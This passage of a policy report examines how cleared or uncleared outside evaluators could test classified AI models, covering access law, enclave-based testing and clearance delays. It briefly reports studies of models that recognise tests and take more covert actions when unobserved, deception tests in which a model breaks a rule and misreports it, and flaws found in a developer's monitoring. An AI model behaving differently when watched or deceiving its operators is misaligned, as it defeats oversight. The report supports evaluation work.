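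JASON survived because it had several customers and supporters in Congress. A new panel of AI evaluators would have neither at first. It would also need to raise questions itself rather than answer those agencies bring to it, as JASON does, because the model's owner might never ask whether the model was misaligned.

### The Safety Board's right of access

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the department's defence nuclear sites. The Board doesn't need an invitation to check them. It belongs to the executive branch, so it is less of an outsider than METR, but it isn't part of the department it checks. In 2020 it had about 100 full-time staff and an annual budget of roughly $30 million, according to *After Turf Wars, DNFSB, DOE Working on Info-Sharing Accord* (Leone, 2020).

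The law, as published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023), requires the Board's five members to be civilian experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party. They may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. The Board can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the sites. It can also require the Energy Secretary to report to it, even when the answer is classified.

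Most importantly for AI evaluators, the law largely reverses the usual need-to-know rule. The Secretary must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that the Board considers necessary, but may turn away an individual who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Supplementary Agreement for MOU* (2022) added that resident inspectors would have access equivalent to that of site employees. This is very close to the "employee-like access" that Anthropic has given METR.

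The Board can't give orders or delay the construction of a new facility. The Secretary must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. The Board's influence depends on seeing problems early and telling people about them.

### Two fights over access

The Energy Department has tried to narrow the Board's access twice. In May 2018 it issued Order 140.1, arguing that the old rules had blurred the distinction between the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and its outside advisers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Safety* (2020) that the order restricted access in ways the law did not. Congress had already strengthened the law in December 2019, replacing "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" (U.S. Code, 2023). The department issued a new order in June 2020.

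This worked for a while. In July 2025 the Board's acting chairman told Congress that the Board had no denials to report from the previous six months (Summers, 2025). By January 2026 the Board was complaining of delays. On 10 March two senior Energy Department officials sent a memorandum telling field offices not to give the Board draft standards or internal deliberations. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

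The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter of protest in April and published both, so outsiders can compare the arguments. The department says the Board may review only standards now in force, at facilities that are both "defense" and "nuclear", and has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves. It also says it must protect the president's and the Secretary's confidential deliberations. The Board replies that the law lets it judge what it needs, and that Congress's ban on its publishing deliberative information would make little sense if the Board never received any. The law does exclude weapon safety from the Board's work, but a later sentence gives the Board any weapons information it needs to do its work.

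The Board has the stronger argument about drafts. Some buildings at the department's sites are outside the Board's remit, as the department points out, but when the department blacks out information about them, the Board cannot check whether it has blacked out anything else.

On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, the nuclear agency paused its support for a Board review while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. Board staff had been reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where a stray current could be very dangerous. They had asked for 33 documents and met with officials twice. In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that it had been unable to carry out the review. It listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history".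 For example, officials had refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules, saying the documents were for internal use.

The Board was also running out of members, with only one of its five seats filled by July, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. It needs three members for a quorum. Some Energy Department officials cited the lack of a quorum to explain why they had not answered certain requests, though the Board says the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on one. The law lets a chair act without a quorum for up to a year, but only in consultation with another member, and a formal recommendation needs that member's agreement. On a plain reading, a Board with one member therefore can't make a formal recommendation.

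The dispute was still open on 23 November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the Board's trouble at the Nevada nuclear site.

An AI evaluator could face similar arguments. A department might say that its evaluator is allowed to test the model now in service but not earlier versions from training, or that records of the model's behavior in an intelligence operation are about the operation, not the model. Each claim might sound reasonable, but together they could keep embedded evaluators from seeing most of what they want to see.

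### FedRAMP and who pays the assessor

FedRAMP uses private assessors on a much larger scale. A company that wants to sell a cloud service to federal agencies usually hires an accredited assessor to test the security controls and write a report. An agency reads the report and decides whether to accept the risk. An accreditation body checks the assessors' competence, and an assessor may not test a system it recently helped prepare.

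FedRAMP shows that private firms can routinely examine sensitive systems against a common standard. It is a weaker precedent for secret models because it covers unclassified systems, and its assessors mostly check whether a service meets a known list of requirements. Nobody has a comparable list for testing whether a model is scheming. The company being assessed also chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor known for being difficult may lose business.

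The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) tries to remove that incentive. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would help fund the system but could not pick a friendly auditor. For classified models, the clearinghouse could draw from a list of cleared organisations, with the agency that controls the model paying instead of the developer. This would work only if there were several cleared organisations, because with one or two the model's owner would know in advance who would do the audit.

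### What a law would have to settle

A law for a cleared outside body should first guarantee access, because the model's owner could renegotiate a contract whenever a request became inconvenient. The Safety Board's law is a good model. It lets the body decide what it needs, and officials can refuse only particular people on narrow grounds. An AI version would have to be more specific about what is covered, and could list weights, saved training checkpoints, monitoring records, draft safety rules and versions held in special access programs. It should also set consequences for refusal. The Board's experience suggests that officials can easily ignore a right of access if there is no penalty, so Congress might bar an agency from putting a model to wider use until the agency has answered an overdue request.

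JASON's troubles are a reason for stable funding. Congress could give the evaluators their own budget or require a multi-year contract with an agency that doesn't use the model. Having more than one sponsor would help, provided each could pay the evaluators directly.

Choosing the members is harder. JASON picks its own, which keeps officials from packing the group but lets a small circle of scientists decide who counts as an expert. For the Safety Board, the law requires the president to nominate a replacement within 180 days of a member's term ending or explain the delay to a Senate committee, yet four of the five seats were empty by July 2026. The president may also be able to dismiss members who cause trouble. The clearinghouse paper predicts that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove a federal trade commissioner, will erode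 neutral oversight by independent agencies. A private group that picks its own members and has a contract required by Congress would avoid both problems, although the government would still control its members' clearances.

The evaluators would also need the right to send Congress reports, classified if necessary, without the agency's permission. The Safety Board must tell the defence committees twice a year which written requests the Secretary has denied, and the Secretary must separately give reasons, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2286c*. Such reports can take a long time to have an effect. Congress took 19 months to answer the 2018 order with a stronger law, and a frontier model may be obsolete in that time. An AI law could shorten the delay by requiring a report within days of each refusal, and by naming the committees that must receive it even when the model is in a program whose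 details officials normally share with only a few legislators.

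## The view that evaluation should stay unclassified wherever possible

A law like the Safety Board's would help only evaluators who could get clearances. Some people would rather keep most of the work unclassified, so that groups such as METR and university researchers rarely need clearances. They accept that a state-controlled model may contain real secrets, but think officials should identify those secrets item by item and leave the rest of the evaluation open.

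One argument for keeping evaluation unclassified is public trust. In August the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the White House's secret testing regime failed at "its most basic objective: to build trust in the population". Another is practical, since foreign researchers and small nonprofits could contribute to unclassified work without a clearance sponsor. However, most of the detailed proposals concern commercial models and fit secret ones less well.

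The Obama administration's executive order on classification already gives officials ways to keep secrecy narrow. A classified document must show which portions are secret. If only a small part is, officials must, whenever practicable, put that part in a classified addendum or write a version that more people can read. Agencies also write classification guides, which tell staff in advance what to treat as secret. A guide for a state-controlled model could make its weights secret and its results on standard deception tests public. But the official who approves the guide may also run the program, so the guide could instead make nearly everything secret.

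### Sorting the material

An evaluation involves several kinds of material, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

| Material | What disclosure could reveal | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model, and perhaps secret data it memorised in training | Strong |
| Training methods | How to build a similar model | Strong for new methods, weak for published ones |
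| Test questions | What the tester knows about a threat, and how to pass the test | Depends on the subject |
| Transcripts | Dangerous answers, gaps in safeguards, or secrets from the training data | Varies from one transcript to the next |
| Scores | What the model can do and where it fails | Usually weak for a single score |
| Safety arguments | Why the developer trusts the model, and how its safeguards work | Weak for the reasoning, stronger for details of the safeguards |

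Classification is easiest to justify for a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. But evaluators rarely need to take a copy with them, because they only want the results of tests run on the model.

Transcripts are probably the hardest part of an evaluation to keep unclassified. If officials have trained a model on intelligence reports, its answers to harmless questions can contain secrets, so someone with a clearance would have to check the transcripts before an uncleared evaluator read them. Officials could instead offer a version trained without the secret data, but it might behave differently from the one in service.

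Test questions may need to be private without being classified. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator can guard against such leaks by keeping its questions on its own computers. Classifying the questions would protect them a little better, but would also restrict who could write them.

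### A nuclear test and a deception test

Supporters of government testing point out that writing and grading a test of an AI model's nuclear-weapons capabilities require the same secret knowledge. A grader without it might mark a confident but wrong answer as dangerous and miss a short answer that solved a real problem. The questions, transcripts and marking scheme may all contain Restricted Data, so an uncleared evaluator can do little of this work.

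A test for deception usually needs no secret facts. A graduate student could invent a company, give the model a task and a rule, and make the task easier to complete by breaking the rule. Because the student built the environment, they would have a record of what the model did, and another student could grade the test by comparing that record with what the model reported.

One exception is a realistic test of an intelligence agency's model, which might have to imitate a secret operation or use secret tools. A test's result could also be sensitive, since an enemy could use a reliable way to make a military model lie to its operators. That might justify withholding one finding for a time, but not requiring a clearance from everyone who writes deception tests.

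Some cyber tests require secret information, such as software flaws known only to the NSA, but others can be built on published flaws.

### What outside access puts at risk

The fullest study of the security risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including developers, evaluators and security specialists. They rated how much each kind of access would help an attacker steal a model, learn enough to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get round its safeguards. Some of their ratings are:

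| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium |

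The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. Queries and evaluation results carry the least risk, but someone with ordinary access can still train a copy on the model's answers. The paper also warns about stolen passwords, accidental leaks and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends, which are familiar security problems that developers already know how to reduce.

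The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative, and most of their examples do not involve third-party evaluation. The most relevant example is LLaMA, a model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of the weights, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk from evaluators who work on the developer's machines.

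The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Google supported the project and developers took part in the workshops, so the paper is unlikely to understate the risks to companies. The authors still reject blanket restrictions. Their other recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Common terms.** Developers and evaluators should agree on what each level of access includes and which tests need it.
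- **Common security practices.** Evaluators should ask only for the access a test requires, and developers should make it hard to extract anything more. The suggested controls include screening evaluators' staff, reviewing logs, closing accounts automatically and agreeing in advance how to report a breach.
- **Learning from experience.** Companies should share information about incidents, and the ratings should change as evidence accumulates.

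A government could adopt most of these for a model it controlled. But the paper covers closed commercial models and leaves out testing by government regulators, so its ratings don't account for weapons secrets or intelligence sources.

### Testing a model without taking it away

The simplest way to protect a model is to have evaluators examine it in a supervised room. In American patent cases, experts often inspect an opponent's source code in a similar way, on a computer with no network connection, and may print only a limited number of pages. This works well against copying, but an uncleared evaluator would still see whatever was on the screen, so officials would have to remove the classified material first.

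Charnock and colleagues say that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as remote employees. This would suit academics who can't move to San Francisco for two months, but it would lose the security advantages of working on site.

Confidential computing, a more ambitious approach, lets two parties run a computation together without either seeing the other's data. The computation runs in an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a report identifying the software it is running, so each party can check that the enclave will do only what they agreed to.

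This was the technology behind the audit pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has five main steps:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties check the signed report against the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
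4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single Nvidia chip. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as nuclear and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own test. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing an earlier measurement by Nvidia. MINT Research noted that the collaboration published its method but no score for the model.

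*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. The 2026 pilot made real progress beyond that trial but did not fully achieve its aim. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's proprietary code, and a Google service verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. A larger model would also need many linked machines, which the team has not yet tried. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, and a government agency would hardly make either faster.

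Related designs would let outsiders check other things. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that posts results to a public registry, where users can confirm that the system they are using passed its tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. In *Auditor in a box*, an open-source language model runs inside an enclave and examines private data using only commands that both sides have agreed on. This design might suit a state-controlled model's monitoring records, which are too sensitive for an uncleared evaluator to read and probably too long for any person to read.

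### The glass-box architecture

Google's pilot was a black-box test, so it could not look for anything hidden in the model's activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" design that would let evaluators study a model's internal computations without obtaining its weights. They could then look for suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer had failed to remove. The design has three parts, which an evaluation would go through in order:

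1. The model runs inside an enclave, so the hardware protects it and can prove which software is running.
2. The evaluator requests measurements through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which returns analytical signals but not the raw weights.
3. The results leave through a "governed egress pipeline", a set of export controls that limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

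The paper uses a formal threat model to specify the attacks the design has to withstand, and analyses the remaining risks. It also describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. It concludes that the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but that engineers still have to build and test the measurement interface. The limit on extraction is therefore a claim about a design, and attackers may find ways round it once the system is built.

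Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has measured how much a similar design slows evaluation. It ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, while a tool from the UK institute recorded the model's activations (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*). Confidential computing added 33–38% to the running time, compared with about 5–7% in ordinary use. The slowdown was greater because the tool makes the main processor send instructions to the AI chips one at a time, and encryption slows every exchange between them.

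Those percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself, which is much larger. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and encryption. Looking inside the model securely took almost five times as long as running it normally, mostly because of the tool. An evaluator running a few thousand prompts could probably tolerate that. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, think better software could recover some of the lost speed.

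Limiting how much data evaluators can take out protects a model's weights well but does little to protect classified facts. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5.1 fills 744 gigabytes, so copying all of it at ten megabytes a day would take about 200 years. But the name of a spy or a key dimension of a warhead would fit in the first few bytes, so a cleared reviewer would still have to read what came out.

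### Whether officials would accept it

These designs mainly protect trade secrets, and even companies have been slow to adopt them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics widely agree secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but that developers have put in place less than is possible.

Security agencies may want stronger protection than enclaves offer. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises against relying on them when the computer's owner may be hostile. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says attackers have regularly bypassed them over the past ten years. Chip makers do not promise that enclaves will withstand physical attacks or supply-chain tampering, and no recognised certification covered this use of enclaves when ANSSI wrote. The agency still recommends enclaves as an extra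 layer of defence, preferably on dedicated hardware.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, whereas ANSSI thinks a determined administrator might be able to do it alone. For classified data, ANSSI's caution seems more appropriate, because the likely attackers include foreign intelligence services.

A government that kept a secret model on its own machines would worry less about a hostile administrator, and an enclave would give it one more barrier against outside evaluators. Evaluators who wanted to hide their questions from the government would have weaker protection, because the government could open the computer and might be able to pressure the chip maker. An enclave could therefore hide those questions from Google more convincingly than from the NSA.

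It is also unclear whether testing through an enclave would count as access to classified information. The executive order defines access as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of such information. An uncleared evaluator who sent in questions and received only an unclassified score would arguably have neither. A cautious security officer could object that any answer from a model trained on secrets might reveal one. The argument for testing without a clearance is therefore stronger when evaluators receive only scores than when they receive transcripts.

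### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation is harder to keep unclassified when evaluators need to see more of a model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that they now need extensive access, because models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Apollo thinks evaluators should assume this affects every black-box test.

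The best evidence comes from Apollo and OpenAI, which edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it.

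Apollo therefore wants evaluators to get the model's raw chain of thought and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to retrain the model. If a developer can stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

The o3 results are good evidence that ordinary tests can understate bad behaviour. They are weaker evidence that activations will reveal it, and in the AuditBench experiments, tools for examining internals helped only sometimes. Still, Apollo's request makes it harder to keep evaluation unclassified. It may be possible to write a deception test without secrets, but running it properly could mean reading or changing a secret model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues rate among the riskier kinds of access. Officials might also treat activations as classified because the model computes them from classified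 weights.

Apollo says deeper access is compatible with security if companies and governments build the infrastructure now, perhaps as isolated test environments, but it leaves the technical details to researchers. As a compromise, the model's operator could suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested and show the evaluator only the resulting behavior. The evaluator would never handle the activations, but would need some proof, perhaps from a secure enclave, that the operator had made the change.

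### When unclassified results add up to a secret

Even if officials agreed that every result was unclassified, they could still classify the collection. The Obama administration's order allows this if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

Suppose an evaluator tested a military hacking model against ten kinds of network equipment. An enemy would learn little from one score but might learn from all ten which equipment the model could not break into. Regular scores over two years could show how fast a secret project was advancing. Hurel and colleagues identify a similar risk for companies, whose evaluation results can reveal a model's range of abilities and the direction of its development.

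The conditions prevent officials from classifying a report merely because it is long. But an uncleared evaluator may be unable to tell when a report meets them, because explaining what the combined results reveal could disclose the secret. A group could get approval to publish each of nine findings and then learn that it may not publish them together.

A classification guide could reduce the uncertainty by listing which combinations are secret, although the list might have to be secret too. It may be more practical for the agency and the evaluator to settle, before testing, which scores will be published, and for officials to review the whole set then. Officials could still object to a surprising result, but they would find it harder to argue that the combination was the problem.

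## Whether enough evaluators could be cleared in time

Even if officials kept most evaluation unclassified, outsiders would need clearances to handle a classified model's weights or read its unfiltered transcripts. American citizens can usually get a clearance, but the average wait is several times longer than a 30-day test. Most foreign staff can't get higher-level clearances.

### How long a clearance takes

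The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, including those of contractors' employees. METR or Apollo Research would count as a contractor. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, reported in September 2026 that contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret. The Top Secret average included 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation, and 126 for adjudication, in which officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

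Those averages cover every case. Officials used to leave out the slowest tenth and report an average for the "fastest 90%", a method Congress established in 2004. By that method, contractors' employees waited an average of 227 days for Top Secret clearances and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). Because the method changed, the rise from 227 to 243 days for Top Secret doesn't show that the process slowed.

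The Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of clearance reform, reports much lower figures for the whole government in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

| Applicants | Cases in the average | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Contractors, reported September 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
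| Whole government, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |

ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that the government-wide figures include a very large number of military recruits. Many are just out of school and presumably have less history to check. An AI researcher is more likely to have foreign relatives, co-authors and former employers, all of which take time to investigate. Many evaluators might therefore have been among the slow cases that the old method left out, and their clearances could take even longer than 243 days.

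The older statistics are also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20%. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that agencies said they had corrected for data from fiscal year 2025 onward. Much of what officials told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 understated the waits, so long-term comparisons are risky. Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in February that average times for initial Top Secret clearances rose from fiscal year 2022 to 2025 and that agencies missed their goals in nearly every phase (Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*).

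DCSA's backlog of pending investigations is growing again. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts it at 98,000 in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. The council's main report gives 121,000 for the same quarter, and neither document reconciles the two figures. Both documents attribute the growth partly to alerts about people who already have clearances, which investigators have to follow up.

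### Other approvals an evaluator needs

Average clearance times don't include the wait for access to an intelligence compartment or a special access program. At a March meeting of the advisory committee on industrial security, contractors complained that problems with nominations for sensitive compartmented information had gone unresolved for more than a year. The minutes (NISPPAC, 2026) also describe an Air Force pilot that cut processing times for compartmented access by 60–80%, though they don't give the original wait in days. For special access programs, the wait depends on how quickly each program's officials act, so a general average would be little help in predicting the wait for a particular model.

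An evaluator that wanted its own secure room could wait longer for the room than for its staff's clearances. Contractors at the March meeting said accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, mainly because of a backlog at a single accrediting organisation. Computer systems were approved faster. DCSA took an average of 64 days to assess and authorise a classified system, against a limit of 90, but that is still more than twice the length of a 30-day test. A cluster large enough for white-box work on a frontier model would probably take longer to authorise than an ordinary office system.

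The March figures gave no average for facility clearances. Since an organisation's senior manager and two security officials need personal clearances first, a facility clearance could easily take as long as theirs, unless the government grants them temporary access. Paperwork can add more time. Contractors said a revised question about agreements with foreign persons took months of internal work to answer. A small evaluator has fewer agreements to search through than an aerospace company, but it may have foreign donors, clients and research partners to disclose. Universities have a further difficulty because DCSA examines their structure as though they were commercial companies.

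A small evaluator should use a cleared developer's or a government laboratory's facility, if it can, rather than build its own. The 2025 defence act created a pilot that would let small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's classified systems. This could help greatly with reading records and running small tests, but it would not by itself supply the AI chips needed to run a frontier model or permission to copy the weights onto those systems.

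### How many evaluators there are

Few people need clearances. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. The 2025 estimate for the whole technical AI safety field was about 600 full-time workers worldwide, many of them employed by AI companies. METR and Apollo probably have a few dozen people each, including managers and operations staff. Even if the government wanted three independent teams of six, it would have to clear only 18 testers.

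Finding 18 American citizens with the right skills could be harder. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the careers of AI researchers, looked at papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2022. It found that of the top researchers working at American institutions, about 37% had taken their first degrees in the United States and 38% in China. These figures don't measure citizenship, since many immigrants have become Americans and some people with American degrees are foreigners, and they don't cover evaluators specifically. But they suggest that an evaluator hiring from the same pool would have a substantial minority of non-citizens, and perhaps a majority.

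Some evaluators work in London, where Apollo began and the UK AI Security Institute has its main office. A British company can't get an American facility clearance, so an American citizen on Apollo's London staff would need to be cleared through an American sister organisation, and would probably have to travel to the United States to use the clearance.

British staff would need an agreement between the two governments, which would be easier to arrange for the institute's officials than for a private evaluator's employees. DCSA's averages don't measure how long such an agreement would take. A British clearance would be no use unless Washington wanted British help, in which case it could probably arrange access for a few officials quickly.

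### A 30-person example

Suppose an evaluator with 30 staff is asked to test a model that the government has just classified as Top Secret. The following mix is an assumption, not an estimate for any real organisation:

- Two American citizens already have Top Secret clearances that the sponsoring agency will accept.
- Thirteen American citizens have never had a clearance.
- Eight people work in the United States but are not citizens.
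- Seven British citizens work in London.

Suppose also, generously, that the evaluator already has a facility clearance, that its staff will work on the developer's premises, and that the model isn't in a special compartment. Agencies allow 30 days for the test, the maximum that Executive Order 14409 gives officials for their own early access to commercial models.

The usual interval between model releases provides another deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, an average of 93 days apart. A government project might not release its models, but it could produce new versions at a similar rate.

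| Time since applying | Staff with Top Secret access | What has happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 2 of 30 | The testing period has ended |
| Day 93 | 2 of 30, perhaps a few more | The developer has replaced it |
| Day 243 | Most of the 15 citizens | The developer has replaced it twice, and a third successor is about five weeks away |
| Eventually | About 15 of 30 | The model is probably obsolete |

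The third row reads "most" because 243 days is an average, and some applicants will take longer. Few applicants are likely to be refused. The head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, all 13 new applicants would probably succeed. The rate could be lower for people with many foreign ties, and it excludes people who never apply because they expect to fail.

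Fifteen cleared people would be enough for two teams of six, a senior manager and the two required security officials. If only 37% of the staff were citizens, there would be 11, enough for those three roles and one team, with two to spare. A group this size can therefore lose half its staff and still do useful work. The larger problem is that the remaining people might have the wrong skills. If the only two researchers who can reliably interpret a model's activations are among the eight non-citizens, neither team could do that part of the test.

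Two people could still achieve something in the first 30 days, since one METR evaluator needed only three weeks to find flaws in Anthropic's monitoring. But these two would be chosen because they already had clearances from previous jobs, perhaps in military intelligence or at a defence contractor, and they might not be their organisation's best testers.

The waits would be longer without the generous assumptions. If the organisation had no facility clearance, and DCSA spent 243 days on its three officials before starting on everyone else, the rest of the citizens would wait an average of 486 days. By then the developer would have replaced the model five times. Approval for compartments would add more time. If the model were classified only as Secret, the average wait for a citizen would fall to 197 days, still far too late for the 30-day test, and one or two of the non-citizens might qualify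 for a limited access authorization.

### Temporary access and priority processing

The most obvious way to shorten the wait is to give citizens temporary access while investigators finish. But according to *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*, a guide on a recruitment site, an employer needs its own facility clearance before it can request temporary access for its staff, and it can't sponsor another company's employees. Anthropic, for example, could not sponsor METR's researchers unless it took them on as consultants.

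The speed of agencies' preliminary decisions gives some idea of how fast temporary access could be. These decisions are based on a few quick checks and let people start a job before their full investigation is complete. In spring 2026 they took about 24 days on average for high-risk jobs, which include Top Secret posts, and 11 days for moderate-risk jobs. The Performance Accountability Council says about 80% of workers can start this way, but many of those jobs may not involve classified material at first, and only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

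If temporary Top Secret access took the same 24 days, an evaluator would have six days of the 30-day period left to test the model. If temporary Secret access took 11 days, the evaluator would have 19. Officials could solve this by starting the period when evaluators get access instead of when the government does. The people who run a compartment or special access program may also refuse to accept temporary access, so temporary access would be least useful for the most restricted models.

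Priority processing would probably help evaluators who are citizens, because there are so few evaluators. Thirty applications would make up about one in every 4,000 or 5,000 cases in the DCSA backlog, so moving them to the front would hardly slow down anyone else. How much time this would save is less certain, because investigators would still have to interview people and wait for records. If the government met its 75-day target for high-risk cases, evaluators would be cleared before the next model on a 93-day cycle, but not within 30 days.

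Government testers can't count on priority either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported on the queue at one of the agencies responsible for the cyber testing process under Executive Order 14409. The figure of 250 doesn't show how long those people had waited, and most of them would probably never have tested AI models. But it weakens the argument that the government can avoid clearance delays by doing the testing itself, at least if it has to hire new staff.

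DCSA hopes that AI will speed up the checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June a DCSA official described using AI to make very small decisions and then pass them to a human, and that the agency said some work had gone from "months to hours". AI could make the investigation much shorter, but even if the 97-day investigation for a Top Secret clearance took no time, the other stages would still take 146 days on current averages.

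Adjudication is now the longest stage, partly because investigators worked through their own backlog and sent many finished cases to the officials who decide them. In March, those officials had about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases waiting. An automated service already handles simpler cases for some agencies. It might approve an evaluator who has always lived in Ohio, but a person would probably still need to review the file of a researcher who has studied in three countries.

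Relying on new software to shorten the waits would also be risky. The Pentagon began building a replacement IT system for background investigations in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz said that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems through fiscal year 2024, expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, and still lacked a reliable schedule. But government-wide waits have fallen in the past year, so shortening them doesn't depend entirely on finishing the system.

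### Clearing people before they are needed

The problem is much easier when the investigation is already finished, as it is for the two cleared people in the example. The Defense Department takes up to two days to accept a clearance from another part of the department. Transfers between departments are harder to judge, because GAO found no reliable data on how often agencies accept one another's clearances. The intelligence agencies are building a system to share vetting records faster.

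An evaluator could hire from the many people who already have clearances. DCSA's continuous vetting program, which automatically checks records for signs of trouble, had about 984,000 enrolments from industry in 2026. Many cleared workers are probably cybersecurity specialists, but few know how to find scheming in a language model, and other contractors compete hard for cleared staff. An evaluator could reasonably hire a few cleared engineers to run the computers and handle security. If it replaced most of its alignment researchers with them, however, it would gain access but lose the expertise that made it useful as an evaluator.

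A better plan is to clear a standing reserve of outside evaluators now. It might contain 20 or 30 citizens from METR, Apollo's American staff, universities and other groups, chosen for their range of skills. They would keep their jobs and test a classified model when an agency called on them. Continuous vetting has made this easier. DCSA stopped offering most routine periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, so a member's clearance would no longer depend on a new investigation every few years.

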